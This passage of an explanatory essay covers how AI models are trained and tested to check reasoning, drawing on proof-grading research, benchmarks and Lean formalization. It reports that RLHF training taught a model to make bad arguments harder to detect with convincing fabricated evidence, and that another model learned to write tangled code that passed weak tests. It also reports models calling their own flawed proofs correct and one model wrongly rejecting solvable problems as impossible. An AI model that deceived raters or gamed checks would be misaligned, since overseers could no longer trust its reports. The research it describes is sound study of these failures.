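|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
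| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option but ended up supporting the other. Training mainly taught it to make bad arguments harder to detect. Its arguments became more consistent, its fabricated evidence more convincing and its causal fallacies subtler.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used an automatic check instead. It rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, imitating how their raters checked code. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. A weak automatic check can therefore do the same damage as hurried human approval. When the researchers instead rewarded answers for being correct, the model was correct more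 often and its remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

These were small models, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes. The experiment did not measure sycophancy, though the same pressure may contribute to it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve of flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic. A reward model trained on such ratings could pass that preference on to the language model.

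Developers have since used answer checks heavily in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes comparison with a known final answer as the conventional way to train mathematical reasoning, and credits it with taking models from poor scores to near the maximum in some competitions within a year. But this doesn't help with a school explanation of lift, which has no final number to compare. Only a handful of people in Babinsky's lecture audiences knew that the equal-transit-time explanation was wrong, and raters who don't know this might reward a fluent version of it.

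### Right answers from bad steps

If the cyclist instead rides for one hour at each speed, the trip is 36 kilometres in two hours, so 18 is the correct average. A solution based on the false rule that "the average speed is always the average of the speeds" also gets 18, so it passes the answer check and training reinforces the rule. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the same criticism of mathematics benchmarks that check only the final answer.

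Many proofs have no final number to check at all. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. At DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, they therefore trained a model to grade proofs. Mathematical experts first scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grading model, or verifier, then listed the problems in each proof and gave its own score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was

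1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could still earn the full reward by correctly giving the second cyclist solution 0 but justifying the score with an arithmetic mistake that wasn't there. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. They multiplied its rating by the first reward, so a correct score with an invented criticism now earned 1 × 0 = 0. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without any loss of accuracy in its scores, although the meta-verifier itself supplied those quality ratings.

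The model that wrote the proofs also needed training to judge its own work. It tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues had it follow each proof with a self-assessment, and rewarded the two together:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its criticism)

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the model labels it worthless and explains why, and 0 if the model labels it correct. The model does best by finding and repairing mistakes before finishing, but if it can't repair them, reporting them still brings a higher reward than calling the proof correct.

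The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. It revised its proofs repeatedly, stopping early if one passed 64 of its own checks. Mathematical experts also assessed the chosen proofs, which is stronger evidence because the model could miss the same error in every check. Automatic grading had replaced human grading by the last two rounds of training, but people set the original standard. This method differs from ordinary approval because those people were experts who could point to the faulty step.

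### Finding the first wrong step

A grader can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so some benchmarks also require the grader to locate the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which trains models to score individual steps, uses one called ProcessBench. A model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that every step is correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves nearly everything scores poorly. For example, a model with 30 per cent accuracy on flawed solutions and 90 per cent on correct ones would score 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / 1.2, or 45 per cent.

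*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) reports how well models checked 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones. GPT-4o, an old model, wrote the proofs, and experts marked the first mistake in each flawed one. In the table, "verdict" is the percentage of proofs that a model correctly called right or wrong. "Exact" also requires the model to name the step the experts marked if the proof is wrong.

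| Model | Olympiad, verdict | Olympiad, exact | University, verdict | University, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3 | 72.3 | 87.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6 | 57.7 | 75.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0 | 53.7 | 76.5 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.1 | 48.0 | 82.0 | 72.0 |

For 16 per cent of the olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 correctly rejected the proof but misidentified the faulty step. Newer models have outperformed all of these, but a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to find than GPT-4o's.

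FaithSieve, a method for improving these scores, splits a proof into small inferences and translates the suspicious ones into the proof language Lean so that a program can check them. This raised GPT-5.4's exact score on the olympiad proofs to 81.4 per cent and Qwen3.5-9B's to 74.0. But the translations had to be faithful. When Wang and colleagues relaxed their test of whether the Lean version meant the same as the original, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9 per cent, slightly below its result without Lean.

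*Hard2Verify* (2025) uses proofs by stronger models and also counts as wrong every step that depends on an earlier mistake. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found about 90 per cent of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify* by running the small model GPT-5.4 mini eight times and rejecting any step that at least one run flagged. This method also produces more false alarms. If each run independently flagged a sound step 5 per cent of the time, at least one of the eight would flag it 34 per cent of the time. Rewriting each proof as short, self-contained pieces and checking them separately caught about as many mistakes with fewer false alarms. The advantage was clearer on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected.

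A model that can write proofs may still grade them poorly. Barkallah and colleagues cite a version of Gemini that won an olympiad gold medal but was only 50 per cent accurate at grading olympiad proofs. Grading also depends on the prompt. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that a person gave 1 point out of 7. GPT-5 mini gave it full marks in all 16 attempts when the prompt included a detailed marking scheme. With a plainer prompt, it gave an average of 2.94 points, and one reply criticised an inequality that the model had called "clear and valid" under the detailed prompt.

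In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) identify two common ways models miss a flaw. A model may repeat the faulty reasoning and accept it, or it may supply a missing argument itself and pass the proof without mentioning the gap. The researchers used the second habit in a prompt that tells the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was substantial. With this prompt and 11 others combined, a 120-billion-parameter model found 137 of the 140 errors used to develop the prompts. With the strictest single prompt, it found 108.

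### Mistakes that people missed

In these benchmarks, people already knew where the mistakes were, but models have also exposed errors that experts had overlooked. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from research physicists and compared models' final answers with the experts'. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

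Astra worked out answers that differed from those solutions, and the disagreement led people to recheck them. It did not read the solutions and point out the faulty steps. Comparing answers is useful, but it can't expose a mistake that the model and the expert share. Chandra and colleagues also graded only final answers, so the score is stronger evidence that Astra can calculate than that all its steps were valid.

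An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, came closer to direct criticism. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the set, revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent.

Models also report errors that aren't there. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. In one false alarm, the judge marked a proof about square numbers as incomplete because the human proof used for comparison also covered cubes, even though the theorem mentioned only squares.

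The largest example combined models with the proof checker Lean. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days. The work exposed many slips in the published arguments, such as misprints and missing conditions, as well as 34 problems that were more noteworthy.

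*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel, its core checking program, did this checking, while the agents had to find proofs for it to check. If the kernel rejected an attempt, the published argument might be wrong, but the agent might also have translated it badly or failed to fill in a step that the author thought obvious. Lean could reject a faulty proof, but somebody or something else had to work out why it was faulty.

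The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that the formal proof takes another route. Experts had relied on the published argument, which, like the wing fallacy, gave a bad reason for a true conclusion.

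After a Lean check, people must also confirm that the formal statement means what it should and that the formal proof follows the written one. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows all the numbers to be 0. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI system can change an argument's meaning until Lean accepts it. The formal proof then establishes the formal theorem, but the prose argument may still be wrong.

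### Arguments that no program can check

Training on proofs might teach a model habits that help with any argument, such as checking what each step depends on or looking for a counterexample. There is little direct evidence either way. Shao and colleagues trained and tested their model on mathematics, and the FaithSieve and Pseudo-Formalization tests also use mathematics. Researchers could test for transfer by training one copy of a model to grade proofs and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then having both judge pairs of everyday arguments, such as a good and a bad appeal to authority.

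Indirect evidence is not very encouraging. The reasoning model o4-mini was no better than GPT-4o at naming everyday fallacies from a bare list, and GPT-5 resolved fewer than half of the conflicts between texts whose reasoning led to different conclusions. But these models differ in much more than their training on checkable problems, and they are now old.

Physics lies between mathematics and everyday argument, because an equation can be correct and still not apply. In one of Chandra and colleagues' problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas from a paper about five-dimensional space-time to a four-dimensional case, much as people misuse Bernoulli's equation to compare two airstreams that started in different states. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem. But without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two other problems as impossible, so a model can also be too quick to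 reject a premise.

Too much suspicion is a particular danger when checking everyday arguments, because a good explanation takes many true facts for granted, whereas a proof grader expects every step to be justified. A model that flagged every unsupported statement would reject the equal-time premise, but it would also reject most correct explanations of lift. To avoid this, it must know or find out which unsupported statements are false.

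A model can check only part of a policy argument. Suppose a council argues that accidents fell by a fifth after one town lowered its speed limit, so every town should do the same. A model could check whether accidents were already falling and whether other towns have similar roads. But no measurement can settle how much extra travel time a prevented accident is worth. An ethical argument may depend almost entirely on judgments like that, though a model can still look for contradictions and unstated premises.

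This makes it hard to build a reward. Shao and colleagues could start from expert scores because experts can usually settle whether a proof has a gap, but the two linguists who labelled comments for CoCoLoFa often disagreed about whether a comment contained any fallacy. A verifier trained to match such labels would partly learn its raters' opinions, so it would share the weakness of approval rewards.

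### Testing the premises of the wing explanation

The wing fallacy is an easier case because experiments can test its premises about air. Naik and colleagues' repair prompt suits the short version, which leaves out the equal-time premise. If a model adds that premise to make the argument work, it should say so.

The model could then test the explanation on a flat plate. The plate's two surfaces are equally long, so air that crossed both in the same time would move at the same speed, and there would be no pressure difference. But a paper aeroplane with flat wings flies. Either a premise is false or the explanation covers only wings with a longer upper surface.

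Inverted flight tests that second possibility. In the earlier calculation, the explanation predicted an upward pressure of about 87 pascals on a wing whose upper surface was 2 per cent longer than its lower one. When the same wing is upside down, its longer surface is underneath, so the explanation predicts the same pressure downwards. But aeroplanes can fly upside down, so the explanation also fails for a wing with unequal surfaces. This still doesn't identify the false premise, because the error could be in the use of Bernoulli's equation.

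Measuring the transit times tests the suspect premise directly. Suppose the lower surface is 1.5 metres from front to back and the upper path is 1.53 metres. At 60 metres per second, the lower air takes 25 milliseconds. To take the same time, the upper air must average 61.2 metres per second. If it actually averaged 75 (an invented figure), it would arrive after 20.4 milliseconds, when the lower air still had about 28 centimetres to go. In Babinsky's smoke experiment, the upper air did arrive first. This rules out equal transit times but doesn't contradict Bernoulli's equation, so a model could keep the correct part of the explanation and replace only the false premise.

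A model could also recite all three tests from a web page that debunks the fallacy. Designing a good test for a less familiar claim would be better evidence that it can examine a premise itself. One such claim is that water split by an island must meet again at the far end. The model might suggest releasing two floats together at the near end and timing each one to the far end.
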